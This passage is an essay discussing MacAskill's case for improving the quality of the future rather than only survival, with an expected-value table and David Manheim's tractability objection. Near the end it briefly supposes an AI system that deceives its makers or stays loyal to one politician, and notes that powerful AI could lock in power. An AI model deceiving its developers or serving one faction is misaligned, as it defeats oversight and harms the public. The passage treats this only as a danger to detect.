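Quality runs from 0%, for a future about as valuable as extinction, to 100%, for the best people could feasibly achieve. Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and the expected quality is 10%. The table shows what various improvements would add.

| Improvement | Survival × quality | Value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% × 10% | 0.080 | – |
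| Survival becomes certain | 100% × 10% | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| Quality becomes the best feasible | 80% × 100% | 0.800 | 0.720 |
| Survival rises by one percentage point | 81% × 10% | 0.081 | 0.001 |
| Quality rises by one percentage point | 80% × 11% | 0.088 | 0.008 |

On these figures, the shortfall in quality accounts for 36 times as much lost value as the risk of not surviving, and a percentage point of quality is worth eight times as much as a point of survival. The result depends heavily on the 10% figure for expected quality. If it were 60%, a point of quality would be worth only a third more than a point of survival.

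MacAskill thinks the expected quality of the future is low because a single serious mistake could lose most of its value. A society might be rich, peaceful and free, and still keep billions of suffering animals or treat conscious AI systems as property. Many people in slave-owning societies saw little wrong with slavery, so the people of 2100 may also fail to notice the worst thing they are doing. Several smaller mistakes can do as much damage if their effects multiply. A future that achieved 70% of what was possible in each of five independent respects would be worth 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of the best possible future.

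People might correct such mistakes as they learned more. MacAskill doubts that they would all come to recognise what is best and want to bring it about. He has more hope for bargains between groups that value different things. If one group cares mostly about Earth and another about distant galaxies, each could get nearly everything it wants. But bargaining can go badly when some groups make threats, and it hardly happens when one group holds all the power.

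The argument is weaker for anyone who thinks that a world of comfortable, free and healthy people is already almost as good as a world can be, because many of the futures open to survivors would then be close to the best possible. MacAskill's case depends on giving substantial weight to views on which far better worlds are possible, and people who reject those views can reasonably put the quality factor much higher.

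He still favours aiming at near-best futures, although he thinks they are unlikely, because few people work on the problem and decisions made this century could last. The first government or company with superintelligence might fix its institutions in place for a very long time, and so might the first settlers of other solar systems. He wants people to reach what he calls "viatopia", a condition from which they could still find out what the best futures are and get to them. That would mean keeping power spread out and putting off irreversible decisions. Popper might have found this proposal more acceptable than most talk of ideals, since it isn't a blueprint of the ideal society and commits nobody to an aim that their successors might not share.

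### Whether anyone can improve the distant future

David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, objects that the size of a problem doesn't show that people can do much about it. The table compares equal improvements in survival and quality, but the same amount of work may not improve both equally.

Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and the expected quality of the future, if we survive, is 10%. If spending $10 million on preventing catastrophe raises the chance of survival by 0.01 percentage points, expected value rises by 0.0001 × 0.10 = 0.00001. If spending the same amount on improving the future raises its expected quality by 0.001 percentage points, expected value rises by 0.80 × 0.00001 = 0.000008, which is slightly less. With these starting values, work on survival is the better choice whenever a percentage point of quality is more than eight times as hard to gain as a percentage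 point of survival.

Making the future good may well be much harder than preventing extinction. People broadly agree on what extinction is, and they can check whether a country has enough vaccines or whether an AI system stops when told to. They disagree about what makes a future good, so a researcher who pushes it in one direction might make it worse. Most attempts to influence society also fade, or only speed up changes that would have happened anyway. And if AI systems soon help with thinking about ethics, people may solve in a week problems that philosophers now spend a career on.

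MacAskill answers that some changes will not fade, because powerful AI could let whoever holds power keep it. If so, the help people expect from later AI systems might come too late, or might reach only the people a ruler allowed to use it. This argument supports work on specific dangers in the next few decades much more than it supports designing far-future institutions. For example, a law that stops a president from giving secret orders to an AI system has a clear purpose, and people can vote for it even if they disagree about how the galaxies should be used.

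Manheim's objection is also weaker when the same work serves both aims. The published training records in Plan A could help regulators spot a system that deceives its makers, which affects survival, and a system loyal to one politician, which affects what kind of world the survivors live in. A funder can support that work without knowing whether quality is eight or eighty times as hard to improve as the odds of survival.
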